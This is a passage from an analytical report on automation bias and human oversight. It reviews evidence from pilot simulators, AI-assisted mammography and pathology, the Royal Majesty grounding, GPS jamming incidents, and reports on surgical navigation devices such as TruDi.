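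When pilots described how they had made their decisions, they also tended to remember signs that they would have expected but that had not been there. A pilot who believes that the other indicators agreed has not knowingly overruled anything, so the case is hard to class as either weak or strong automation bias. A surgeon who sincerely reports having checked a landmark may likewise be remembering what a normal operation looks like.

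In an earlier simulator experiment described by Jovchevski and colleagues, an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and 75% complied. Only 25% of pilots using a traditional checklist made the same mistake. The situation was evidently confusing enough to mislead some pilots without the automated advice, but that advice tripled the error rate.

### Failing to look, and looking without being persuaded

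The studies of pilots show what the pilots did but not where their checking failed. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes experiments with students designed to find out. In the first, 80 students used a simple flight simulator to track a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

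On six occasions, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of the six. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one person followed none. On six other occasions, the aid failed to announce an event. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid still improved their overall score, from 83.7 to 88.7 correct responses out of 100.

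On average, these students guessed that the machine gave correct instructions 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Despite underestimating its accuracy, they followed it over gauges that they knew were always right.

Skitka then gave 70 other students a written scenario, so they did not have to check the gauges themselves. The students read that a flight computer indicated a problem in one engine while the gauges indicated a problem in the other, and they were told what percentage of the time each source was right. These percentages varied across the 18 choices they made. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the average was 0.01. When one source was more reliable, most students followed it. Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had failed to check the gauges, rather than checking them and discounting what they saw.

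The average doesn't show that many students leaned moderately towards one source or the other. The scenario also stated what the gauges meant and how far to trust them, which would otherwise have been the hardest part of the task. But the conclusion fits the results from Manzey's simulated life-support system, where only one of the 11 people who followed the wrong diagnosis had taken in all the contrary evidence.

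In laboratory tasks where a reading has only one meaning, such as a gauge in the red, people rarely side with a machine against evidence they have understood. But an image reader looking at a faint shadow, or a surgeon looking at inflamed tissue, has to decide what it means, and the machine's output may influence that decision.

### Mammograms the AI got wrong

AI marks on a mammogram resemble surgical navigation only partly, since the radiologist doesn't steer an instrument and can't touch the tissue.

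Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tracked the eyes of ten readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 cases unaided, then judged the same cases six weeks later with a commercial AI program that marked suspicious areas and gave each a score. The researchers had chosen the cases so that the AI was wrong unusually often. The AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers and raised false alarms on 14 of the 20 cases without cancer.

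For the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. For its 14 false alarms, their specificity rose from 21% to 39%. With the AI, they were less likely to recall a patient in both groups of cases, so they were not simply following it.

In one normal case, six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area when working unaided, but only two did with the AI, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The program had put three marks on the images, with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. A low score may have reassured readers about an area that would otherwise have worried them, even though the program counted the mark as a prompt.

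Readers also looked less in cases where the AI had missed the cancer, making 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eye) per second, down from 0.47. This drop is probably too small to explain the missed cancers, though AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* treats it as the mechanism. If each look had the same independent chance of finding the cancer, 6% fewer looks would reduce detection from 71% to about 69%. Readers may have withdrawn most of those looks from the spot where the cancer was, which would not show up in an average over the whole image. Otherwise, many of them must have looked at the cancer and either not noticed it or decided that it was harmless.

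Every reader worked unaided first and with the AI six weeks later, so some of the change could come from the order. Readers may have become more cautious about recalling patients for reasons unrelated to the AI. However, Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers as finding that gaze changed only when the AI was wrong. A general change in reading habits should have appeared in the other cases too. The readers also had little experience with AI, and all used one company's program.

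In another eye-tracking study, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI support. They also spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. The researchers call this a more efficient search, which it is as long as the AI has marked the right areas. Both studies' findings can be true. Suppose an AI misses 10% of cancers, and readers' sensitivity for those cancers falls by 32 percentage points. Overall sensitivity then falls by 3.2 points, but a 3.6-point improvement on the other 90% of cancers would offset this.

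### Wrong categories and wrong percentages

Other imaging experiments are less like navigation because the machine rated the whole image without marking a location. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, a standard set of categories for how suspicious a mammogram looks. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, explains that the radiologists believed the suggested ratings came from a new AI product, when in fact the researchers had written them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

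| Radiologists' experience | Correct rating after right advice | Correct rating after wrong advice | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

These differences overstate the harm done by wrong advice because the baseline is right advice, which presumably helped, rather than unaided reading. For instance, if inexperienced radiologists would have rated 50% of the mammograms correctly on their own, wrong advice would have lowered their accuracy by about 30 percentage points, and right advice would have raised it by about the same amount.

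For *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues asked 28 pathologists, trainees and other pathology staff to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue without AI advice. Two weeks later, they estimated again with a real AI model's figure on the screen. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold for one kind of DNA test.

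In 38 of the 560 AI-aided estimates (7%), an expert who had been right at first switched to the same wrong side as the AI. In another 29, the AI's correct figure led an expert who had been wrong to switch to the right side. Rosbach and colleagues describe the experts as largely unwilling to adopt advice that contradicted their first judgement.

The 7% is easy to misread because its denominator includes estimates on which nobody could have been misled, either because the AI was right or because the participant was already wrong. Suppose the AI was on the wrong side of the threshold a quarter of the time, and participants had initially been right in 80% of those cases. They could then have been misled 112 times, and 38 is about a third of that. However, people's estimates of tumour cells vary from one occasion to the next, so some of the 38 would probably have crossed the threshold without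 any advice. A group that estimated twice without the AI would have shown how many.

### What experience changes

In Dratsch's experiment, very experienced radiologists rated over twice as many mammograms correctly after wrong advice as inexperienced ones did, but still got more than half wrong. The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years' practice, according to Imaging Technology News (2023). In Kücking's study of 210 people making a diagnosis with an AI system, physicians, those with certified training in wound care and those who were better at the diagnosis agreed less often with the system's wrong recommendations.

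In the 1998 study, by contrast, experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to miss events that the automation had failed to announce, as Jovchevski and colleagues point out. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* also concludes that complacency affects both beginners and experts, and that simple practice does not overcome it.

Part of the conflict may come from comparing different errors. Dratsch and Kücking measured how often people accepted a wrong answer, and people who know the subject well have a better answer to compare it with. The pilots failed to notice something that no one had pointed out. Knowledge helps less there, because pilots have to look before they can use it. The experienced mammography readers showed the same contrast. With the AI, they dismissed more false alarms but missed more of the cancers that it had not marked. The study included no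 beginners, so it can't show whether experience made the contrast larger or smaller.

Another possible reason is that years of work teach people about the machine as well as the job. Dratsch's radiologists knew mammograms well but were new to the supposed AI, whereas an airline captain has flown thousands of hours in which the automation was right. If so, a surgeon who operated freehand for years before using navigation should be harder to mislead than an equally senior surgeon who has always used it, but nobody seems to have compared the two.

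Expertise may also suit some kinds of evidence better than others. *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* contrasts novice pilots, who calculate when to begin a descent, with experienced ones, who may recognise the right moment by looking out of the window. Recognition works for physical cues such as size and colour, but digital displays and layered information require something closer to analysis, and an expert used to recognising situations at a glance may not stop to do it. Experienced surgeons might therefore be good at sensing that bone feels wrong under the drill but no better than trainees at spotting that two figures on a screen don't match.

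### When following the machine is reasonable

Some of this behaviour may be sensible. Suppose an AI marks 90% of cancers and 10% of normal cases, and a radiologist sees a shadow that on its own has a 10% chance of being cancer. If the AI doesn't mark it, Bayes' rule gives

$$\text{odds of cancer} = \frac{0.10}{0.90}\times\frac{0.10}{0.90} = \frac{1}{81}$$

The chance of cancer falls to about 1.2%, assuming that the AI's errors are unrelated to how the shadow looks to the radiologist. A radiologist who would have recalled the patient at 10% might well decide not to at 1.2%. That radiologist has considered the shadow and given the AI's output fair weight, and will occasionally miss a cancer as a result. Alberdi (2009) questions the habit of attributing such misses to complacency, because this habit may lead designers to treat complacency as the main risk.

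In Taib's test set, however, a negative result from the AI told readers almost nothing about whether a patient had cancer. The program missed 35% of the cancers and correctly judged only 30% of the normal cases to be normal, so cancers and normal cases were about equally likely to get a negative result. The readers could not have known this. If they trusted the AI as much as a good program deserves in ordinary screening, they would have missed more cancers in this test without being biased. The experiment can't distinguish that from excessive trust. To do so, researchers would have to tell readers how often the AI misses cancers, vary the figure, and see whether the readers adjust.

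People seem to use their own evidence to some extent. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, an aid gave a simple form of spatial guidance by recommending a manoeuvre to the left or right. Participants followed it 75.3% of the time when it was right and 56.6% of the time when it was wrong. This difference corresponds to a d′ of about 0.5, which means they could tell good advice from bad only slightly, roughly as well as people judging an overlay of teeth.

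Reasonable weighting cannot fully explain why people follow a machine against the evidence. Skitka's students knew that their gauges were always right, so they should have given no weight to instructions that contradicted the gauges, yet they followed about two thirds of those instructions. The pilots broke a rule they endorsed. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes an experiment with chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed incorrect AI advice even after being told that the system was unreliable.

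### Anchors, deadlines and blame

That last result is consistent with anchoring, the tendency to start from a number or answer one has just seen and adjust too little, even when it carries no information. Rosbach's team scored how far each estimate moved towards the AI's figure, from 0 for no movement to 1 for adopting the figure outright. A pathologist who changed an estimate from 41% to 51% after seeing an AI figure of 61% would score 0.5. The average score without a time limit was 0.49.

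Moving halfway could be anchoring, but the formula for combining two estimates also gives the midpoint when they are equally accurate and independent. The movement helped overall, since the average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points with the AI when pathologists had no time limit. The score is also flawed because someone who ignored the AI completely but gave a slightly different estimate the second time would still score above zero. A better test would show some pathologists a figure they knew to be random, because they would have no good reason to move towards it unless they were anchored.

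Time pressure seems to make people lean on the machine more, but it isn't the main reason they follow it. Rosbach's participants had ten seconds for half of the images. With the countdown, the average reliance score rose from 0.49 to 0.55, a small but statistically significant change. Participants overturned 19 correct judgements with the countdown and 19 without it. Their new answers were off by 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, although with so few cases the difference could be chance. Rosbach and colleagues cite one earlier experiment in which time pressure increased reliance and another in which it reduced reliance. They also note that a countdown for each image is unlike the pressure of a real working day, which comes from the number of cases waiting. A surgeon's deadline is probably more like the pressure of a working day.

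Fear of blame could make an expert more or less likely to check the machine. A surgeon who overrides the navigation and injures a nerve may find the injury harder to explain than one who followed the screen. But a surgeon who expects to answer for the result also has a reason to check. Mosier and colleagues made some pilots accountable for their performance and found no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the experimenters had told them, were more likely to check the automation against other cues and made fewer errors. This is a correlation, and careful people may be more inclined to feel accountable.

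A feeling of shared responsibility seems to work in the opposite direction. Among Skitka's students, those who said that the aid let them offload responsibility followed more of its wrong instructions (r = 0.66), though they answered afterwards and may have said so because they had relied on it. Students in a simulator face no lawsuit or disciplinary hearing, yet they followed the aid, so fear of blame isn't necessary to produce these errors. None of these experiments made some people answer for overriding a machine that turned out to be right and others for following one that was wrong, so they didn't test whether fear of blame adds to the errors.

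Self-doubt is harder to rule out. Aviation Today suggests that a pilot who has not been following events closely may assume the computer knows something the pilot has missed. A surgeon who looks up from the endoscope and finds the crosshair in an unexpected place could easily think the same. When Skitka's written scenarios removed this doubt by telling people exactly what both sources showed and how reliable each was, the overall preference for the computer disappeared. Surgeons in the operating room rarely have reliability figures for either source.

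## What accident and incident records show

The officers of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* had a position display that had worked well for three years. On the night of 10 June 1995, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard, the ship ran onto a sandy shoal about 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket. Its officers believed they were about 17 miles away, in the deep-water lanes that lead to Boston. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue totaled about $7 million. Investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) questioned the officers, tested the equipment and recovered the ship's logs. The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) therefore gives an unusually full account of how people failed to notice a machine's error for many hours.

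### How the ship lost its position

The ship steered by GPS. About 52 minutes after it left port on 9 June, the GPS antenna cable came loose. The cable lay exposed on the bridge roof, where people sometimes walked, but the Board could not establish what had damaged it.

Without satellite signals, the receiver switched automatically to dead reckoning. It estimated the ship's position from the last known position, speed and compass heading, without correcting for sideways drift from wind and current. An east-north-easterly wind was pushing the ship off its track at about half a knot, or roughly one mile for every 35 it sailed, and nobody noticed for more than 33 hours.

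The receiver did give a warning. It chirped for one second and then showed "SOL" and "DR" in small letters near the coordinates, meaning it had no satellite solution and was using dead reckoning. But the receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch sat, and the installer had left its connection for a loud external alarm unused.

The receiver marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot, made by a different manufacturer, was not programmed to read that mark. Its designers had expected a receiver that had lost its satellite signal to send blanks or a frozen position. The radar screen, which included a map of the route, kept showing the ship on its planned track.

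The autopilot's one safeguard against bad GPS data was an alarm that sounded if its own dead reckoning differed from the receiver's position by more than 200 metres. Once the receiver was also using dead reckoning, from the same compass and speed log, the two positions agreed almost exactly, so the alarm did not sound before the ship reached the shoal. The officers had come to rely on the alarm because it usually sounded when the GPS was unreliable.

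The captain also required his officers to plot the ship's position on a paper chart every hour. The officers took the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so their plots matched the radar map but were not an independent check on it.

The bridge had an independent check on the GPS. Loran-C, an older system that used radio stations on land, showed the correct position where the ship grounded. The second officer testified that he regarded it as a backup and did not use it to verify the GPS. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two at 17:00 and 18:00 on the second day, and that Loran-C put the ship about a mile south-east of the GPS position. If the drift was steady, the ship was by then about 14 miles west of the GPS position. The Board concluded that nobody had been deliberately cross-checking the two systems. The chief officer may have been remembering what the comparison normally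 showed, much as the pilots in Mosier's study remembered signs of an engine fire that were not there.

### Buoys, lights and white water

The captain expected to pass a buoy at the entrance to the Boston lanes and asked the chief officer about it three times. At about 18:45, an echo appeared on the radar at roughly the expected time, on the buoy's mark on the radar map. The ship passed the object at 19:20, but glare from the setting sun kept the chief officer from seeing what it was. He told the captain that they had passed the buoy and that he had detected it on radar. The captain didn't ask whether he had seen it. The object was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck and was 15 miles from the entrance buoy.

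The second officer took over at 20:00, and the chief officer did not tell him how he had identified the buoy. The second officer then shortened the range of the radar from 12 miles to 6, which kept Nantucket off the screen. At about 20:30 a lookout reported a yellow light, and soon both lookouts reported several high red lights off the port side. The red lights were on radio towers on Nantucket and could not normally be seen from the shipping lanes. The second officer acknowledged the reports but took no action. When the captain came to the bridge shortly afterwards, nobody mentioned the lights.

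The second officer never saw the next buoy in the lanes, but when the captain asked about it at 21:45 and again at about 22:00, he said both times that he had. He later testified that he said so because he had "checked the GPS and was on track", and because the radar had perhaps failed to reflect the buoy.

A few minutes after the captain left, a lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer acknowledged this report too, and the ship sailed through the water. At 22:20 the ship lurched off course. The captain ran to the bridge, switched on the second radar at a range of 12 miles and saw Nantucket less than 10 miles away. He ordered a hard turn to the right, but the ship grounded before the helmsman could respond.

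Sorting these events by the five steps to a caught error shows how many different failures the accident contained.

| Source of evidence | What happened | Step that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot's position alarm | Compared two positions calculated from the same inputs | Contrary evidence exists |
| Letters on the GPS receiver | Officers copied the coordinates without noticing them | Seeing a mismatch |
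| Loran-C | Nobody deliberately compared it with the GPS | Looking |
| Depth of the water | The depth alarm was set to zero, as in port, and nobody displayed the depth | Looking |
| Radar echo near the first buoy | The chief officer accepted it without identifying the buoy by eye | Looking |
| Lights on Nantucket | The second officer acknowledged the reports | Seeing a mismatch or blaming the machine |
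| Missing second buoy | The second officer suspected the radar | Blaming the machine |
| Blue and white water | The second officer acknowledged the report | Unclear |

Two rows are uncertain because the Board's account doesn't include how the second officer interpreted the lights or the water. He may not have realised that they were out of place, or he may have realised it but trusted the display more.

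The missing buoy is a clearer case. The second officer blamed the radar, which was accurate, rather than the GPS. On its own, this explanation was not absurd. Suppose, for illustration, that the GPS is many miles out on one voyage in 1,000, and that a ship fails to detect one buoy in 20 when it is on the correct track but always misses the buoy when it is far off course. A missing buoy then raises the chance that the GPS is wrong to only about 2%. Now suppose that lookouts report unexplained high red lights on one night in 100 when the ship is on the correct track, and always when it is far off course. If the two clues are independent, together they raise the chance to about two in three. The second officer seems to have explained each clue separately, which left him with no reason to doubt the GPS. Even a 2% chance of being miles off course near dangerous shoals would have justified checking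 the Loran-C.

The captain, by contrast, asked a sensible question about evidence from outside the display and got a false answer. A senior surgeon who asks a trainee whether the landmark check was fine depends on the trainee's answer in the same way.

The NTSB gave four probable causes: the officers' overreliance on the automation, the cruise line's failure to train them properly, flaws in the design of the bridge system and its procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on signs that the ship was off course. It concluded that the watch officers were in effect "sailing the map display". It also estimated that the depth alarm, if set to its usual 3 metres, might have warned them as much as 40 minutes before the grounding. That warning would not have required the officers to trust the automation any less.

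Investigators who know how a voyage ended can easily pick out the clues that mattered, but for the officers those clues came up during hours of uneventful sailing. The officers also testified after an accident for which they could be blamed, so the logs and equipment tests are firmer evidence than their explanations.

### Ships with false or missing signals

Ships now lose GPS through deliberate interference as well as through rare faults such as a loose cable. Jamming drowns out the satellite signals, and spoofing replaces them with false ones. Harding (2026) reports in *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* that jamming near the Strait of Hormuz was affecting up to 1,000 ships a day in November 2026, and that shipping companies were retraining crews in traditional navigation.

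The container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground near Jeddah, in the Red Sea, on 10 May 2025. *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding* (Schuler, 2025) reports a ship-tracking company's conclusion that false signals had given the crew a wrong position. According to the law firm HFW, the ship reportedly appeared to be further south than it was, and at one point 80 km inland. Eleven days after the grounding, EUNAVFOR ASPIDES (2025), the EU's naval mission in the area, advised ships between Port Sudan and Jeddah to consider finding their position by non-electronic means.

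No official investigation of the grounding seems to be public, so any account of which step failed is a guess. Any officer would reject a position 80 km inland. If the crew saw such a position, they knew the GPS was wrong, and their problem was finding out where they were. A smaller shift earlier would have been much harder to notice.

Crews can run aground even when they know the GPS has failed. *Loss of GPS leads to groundings, disruption and delay* (The Navigator, 2025) describes a ship that lost its signal in the Red Sea. The crew switched to the estimated position on their electronic chart. Hours later they noticed an odd colour on the sea and took it for seaweed, much as the second officer of the *Royal Majesty* had found a harmless explanation for what he saw in the water. The ship hit a coral reef at 11.3 knots, more than 40 miles from the position on the chart.

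In the best-documented recent case, the ferry *Marco Polo* lost its GPS signal off southern Sweden in October 2023 and strayed to the wrong side of an island in patches of thick fog. It struck a shoal at 05:13, sailed on, and ran hard aground 11 minutes later. According to the Swedish Accident Investigation Authority's *MARCO POLO* (2025), the crew did not realise at first that the ship had run aground. The investigators blamed poor procedures for navigating without GPS and a bridge crew that relied on a single method of navigation, and they criticised the handover between watches. They did not name interference as the cause. The accident closely resembles the grounding of the *Royal Majesty* nearly three decades earlier.

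### The TruDi reports

Surgery has produced far more incident reports than full investigations. The best-known recent reports concern TruDi, a navigation system for sinus operations. Its supplier, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning to it in 2021. In February 2026, Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* described the reports the FDA had received since then.

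In the about three years that TruDi was on the market before the change, the FDA received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury, according to Babel's *Medical device manufacturers are actively integrating AI into their devices*, which summarises the Reuters findings. Modern Diplomacy's *As AI Enters Surgery, Reports Mount of Complications and Mistakes* (2026) cites at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events by November 2025, with at least ten people injured. The injuries included leaks of the fluid around the brain, punctures of the skull, and strokes after damage to major arteries.

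Two patients who had strokes are suing in Texas over operations that used TruDi. In the first operation, in June 2022, the system allegedly misled the surgeon about where the instruments were inside the patient's head (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1436*). The second was in May 2023. The database names the same surgeon in both cases, so they are weaker evidence about the device than two cases from unconnected hospitals would be. One suit alleges that TruDi was arguably safer before machine learning was added.

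Both companies deny the allegations. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence links its AI to the injuries. Acclarent says it distributed the device but did not make it, according to Aaj News' *AI-enhanced medical device faces scrutiny after injury reports*. Reuters could not verify the patients' claims, and notes that reports to the FDA may be incomplete and are not meant to establish causes. The reports therefore cannot support Modern Diplomacy's statement that most of the injuries resulted from wrong information from the system.

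The rise is too large to be chance. Eight reports in three years is about 2.7 a year, and 100 in the four years after the change is about 25 a year, roughly nine times as many. But without the number of operations, nobody can turn these counts into rates. If surgeons used TruDi nine times as often after 2021, the number of reports per operation would not have changed. Staff may also have become more willing to report problems with a product that had AI in it, and lawsuits can prompt reports of old cases. Hospitals also fail to report many problems, so the true numbers could be higher in both periods. The figures are a good reason to investigate the software, but they can't show that the machine learning hurt anyone.

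One fault in the system is better established. According to an FDA recall entry, one version of the software displayed the tip of a TruDi curette, a scraping instrument, in the wrong position. The entry lists leaks of fluid from around the brain, impaired vision and damage to the base of the skull as possible results. It does not mention machine learning, and an ordinary error in the stored shape of a tool could cause the same mismatch.

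Even if wrong guidance did cause some of the injuries, the surgeons may have had no way of noticing. The carotid artery runs behind bone, where an endoscope can't show it. A surgeon who saw and felt nothing unusual before the injury did not override any contrary evidence, so the case would fail at the first of the five steps. To tell whether a surgeon did override such evidence, an investigator would need to know what was on the screen, what the endoscope showed and when the surgeon last tested the registration, none of which is included in counts of reports.

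### Earlier warnings about surgical navigation

Navigation displays could mislead users even before machine learning. AORN's *FDA Recalls Brainlab's Cranial Image-Guided Surgery System* describes a recall in the FDA's most serious class, issued because the display could fail to match the patient's anatomy. The recall covered every version of the company's head navigation software before 3.0. Brainlab first told users about the problem in April 2013 and sent further information in May 2015.

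In June 2017 the FDA widened the warning with *Navigational Accuracy Errors Associated with Frameless Stereotaxic Navigation Systems*, addressed to neurosurgeons and to ear, nose and throat, orthopaedic, and mouth and jaw surgeons. Frameless systems track the patient with markers instead of a rigid frame bolted to the head. According to the American Society of Anesthesiologists' summary, *Frameless Stereotaxic Navigation Systems* (2017), some accuracy errors had led to deaths and serious injuries, and others to abandoned or prolonged operations. The FDA believed that many factors contributed to the errors and that no system was riskier than the rest.

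Later notices describe more specific faults. In August 2019, Medtronic wrote to customers about inaccurate automatic registration in deep brain stimulation, an operation to place electrodes in the brain. The FDA's *Medtronic Recalls StealthStation Auto-Registration Feature* repeats the company's advice to verify accuracy after registration and before navigating. In November 2021, the company sent notices about a biopsy program whose depth gauge could stop matching the rest of the screen and show the needle in the wrong place. The FDA attributes the fault to software design, and the company's remedy included a placard with a warning and instructions.

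An attentive surgeon had a chance to notice the biopsy program's fault, because the depth gauge could contradict other information on the same screen. A bad automatic registration gives no such sign, so it is harder to catch.

Incident reports can easily mislead. For example, RAPS's *FDA, Medtronic Warn on Surgical Navigation Device* groups 196 reports of accuracy problems with a Medtronic tracker by whether they mentioned another company's instrument.

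| Outcome | Other company's instrument mentioned | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 2 | 0 |
| Serious injury | 11 | 23 |
| Malfunction only | 15 | 145 |
| Total | 28 | 168 |

Patients died or suffered serious injury in 46% of the first group and 14% of the second. Much of this difference could come from how the reports were written, because people probably write fuller reports when a patient has been hurt, and a fuller report is more likely to name the instrument. The FDA advised against using instruments that it had not cleared for use with the system, but said that the reports contained too little information to determine whether the other companies' instruments had contributed to the harm.

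### The errors that nobody reports

Calculating a catch rate requires counting both the errors that overseers caught and the ones they missed. Incident records contain mostly missed errors, and mainly those that hurt someone. Suppose a hospital's records show ten injuries from wrong guidance. If its surgeons caught ten other errors in the same period, they caught half, but if they caught 990, they caught 99%. The records would look the same in both cases, because a surgeon who spots a bad registration usually just registers again and carries on.

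Officers on the *Royal Majesty* had also caught GPS errors before the accident. According to the NTSB, the GPS signal sometimes deteriorated for a few minutes, and the map on the radar jumped about, which the officers called "chopping". The position alarm usually sounded, and they had learned to switch the autopilot to a mode that held a steady course until the GPS recovered. The cruise line moved the antenna four months before the accident to reduce the problem, and the crew complained much less afterwards.

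These faults are on record only because the ship later ran aground. An analyst who counted the earlier episodes might have rated the officers as excellent at monitoring their GPS, because they dealt with the faults that set off an alarm. But they missed the last fault, which set off no alarm. The earlier episodes may even have made it harder to catch, because the receiver showed "SOL" and "DR" each time and the officers had perhaps learned to ignore them.

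Occasionally a caught error is recorded because it cost someone money. The Navigator describes a second ship in the Red Sea, whose GPS placed it in a desert as it prepared to leave port. The captain refused to sail without a working GPS. The interference lasted more than a week, and the ship's owners and the company that had chartered it had a long dispute over the delay.

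## How checking and skill decline with use

A long period of reliable performance, like the one the *Royal Majesty*'s officers had with their position display, can weaken human oversight in two ways. People may learn to check the machine less, and they may become less able to check it because they no longer practise working out the position themselves. A surgeon who has only stopped checking can start again at the next operation, but one who has lost the skill may miss an error even when checking every time.

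### Learning to check less

The classic experiments on complacency are in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). Forty people used a desktop flight simulator over four half-hour sessions. They followed a target with a joystick and pumped fuel between tanks while an automated system monitored the gauges and corrected faults. The system missed some faults, which participants had to catch themselves.

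*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives more detail on what appears to be the first of these experiments, which had 24 adult participants. Sixteen faults occurred in each ten-minute block. The system fixed 14 of them in every block for some participants and nine in every block for others. For the rest, it alternated between 14 and nine from block to block. When the system missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice that a gauge had drifted off centre.

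In the first ten-minute block, the constant-reliability and alternating-reliability groups differed in how many of the faults missed by the system they caught, but the difference could have been due to chance. In all 11 later blocks, the constant-reliability group caught significantly fewer. After the fourth block, the alternating group was catching more than 80%, while the constant group's rate stayed low. The 1993 article, which covers both experiments, reports that the groups diverged at about 20 minutes.

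The constant group knew how to spot faults, since both groups had caught them at similar, high rates when they monitored the gauges without automation. In the 1993 article, people also detected faults very efficiently when watching the gauges was their only task, however reliable the system was. The constant group apparently missed faults because they had other work to do and had stopped watching the gauges.

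It made no significant difference whether the constant system fixed 14 faults or nine, although the groups were small enough to hide a moderate difference. A system that misses seven faults every ten minutes is not reliable, so complacency may come from a machine's steadiness as much as from its quality. One reason may be that when a participant missed a fault, the gauge went back to normal after ten seconds, so people who had stopped looking got no sign of what they were missing. A surgeon also gets no sign when the navigation drifts by 3 mm and no harm results.

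For the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched the automated monitoring off. The constant group then caught more faults than before, but still fewer than the alternating group, so losing the automation did not fully undo their habit of checking less.

In surgery, serious failures are perhaps hundreds of operations apart rather than minutes, and the surgeon has far more at stake than a volunteer at a desktop computer. The rarity of failures probably makes surgeons check less, while the higher stakes probably make them check more. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that complacency would also be a problem with systems that were 99% to 100% reliable, but they did not test any.

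Navigation often gets worse gradually, and a good start may make the decline harder to notice. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* describes an experiment with aids whose reliability fell without warning. When an aid started out right 90% of the time, its reliability had to fall further than in the comparison condition before people judged that it had failed. The gap was still there after 100 trials.

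### What a run of successes proves

A surgeon who has navigated 100 operations and never found the system wrong will naturally feel entitled to relax. If p is the true rate of serious errors and each operation is independent, the chance of 100 clean operations in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. The largest error rate that the record leaves reasonably open is the one that would produce such a run only 5% of the time:

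$$(1-p)^{100} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 0.03$$

After 100 clean operations, the true rate of bad registrations could still be as high as about 3%. As a rule of thumb, the upper bound (with 95% confidence) is 3 divided by the number of clean cases. To lower that bound to one in 500, the surgeon would need about 1,500 clean operations, which would take 15 years at 100 a year.

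A run of 100 operations without a system error is good evidence against frequent errors. If the system were wrong in 10% of operations, such a run would happen about once in 38,000 tries. But the run hardly helps the surgeon distinguish between low error rates. It would happen 82% of the time if the error rate were one in 500 and 98% of the time if it were one in 5,000, although a check is worth ten times as much at the higher rate.

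A clean record may also come mostly from easy cases. If only ten of the 100 operations were long or had a target far from the markers, the surgeon has just ten clean results for such operations, and their error rate could be as high as 26%.

Worse, "clean" only means that nobody noticed an error. If the surgeon catches half of the bad registrations and the rest never come to light, the upper bound doubles to about 6%. If the surgeon catches only 20%, it rises to about 15%.

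### How a small loss of skill spoils a check

In the earlier example, a surgeon whose own estimates had a spread of 2 mm, and who stopped at any disagreement of 8 mm or more, made about one needless stop for every three errors caught. Suppose lack of practice widens that spread to 3 mm. With the same rule and error rate of one in 500, the surgeon would make about 11 needless stops for every error caught.

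The surgeon might not realise that their judgement had slipped. They would notice only that their checks kept raising false alarms, and might reasonably conclude that checking was a waste of time. Less skill can therefore lead to less checking, which means less practice.

In the German survey, Bahner-Heyne and colleagues asked 213 surgeons whether repeated use of navigation harms surgical skills. On average, the surgeons denied that it was harming their own skills but agreed that it could hold back novices. They also rated the systems as reliable, said they trusted them, and felt better oriented during an operation with navigation than without it.

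The distinction between senior surgeons and trainees makes some sense, because a senior surgeon learned to operate without the screen and a trainee may never do so. But all the respondents used navigation, and a surgeon who always has it on gets little chance to find out how well they would do without it. The few existing measurements do not support the surgeons' view. Experiments on trainees have not found a clear loss, although they were too small to rule one out. The only clear decline is among experienced doctors, in a study that cannot establish its cause.

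### Trainees who learn with the machine

The Berlin and Leipzig group that tested the self-stopping drill also measured how it affected people's understanding of the operation. The 14 novices had injured the simulated vein only when working without the drill's help, but an experienced surgeon rated the quality of their work about equally with and without it. The experimenters interrupted each operation to ask where the drill was, what the novices had done so far, what was unusual about this patient and how much time they still needed.

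| Measure | Unaided | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| Overall workload (0–20) | 9.3 | 13.5 |
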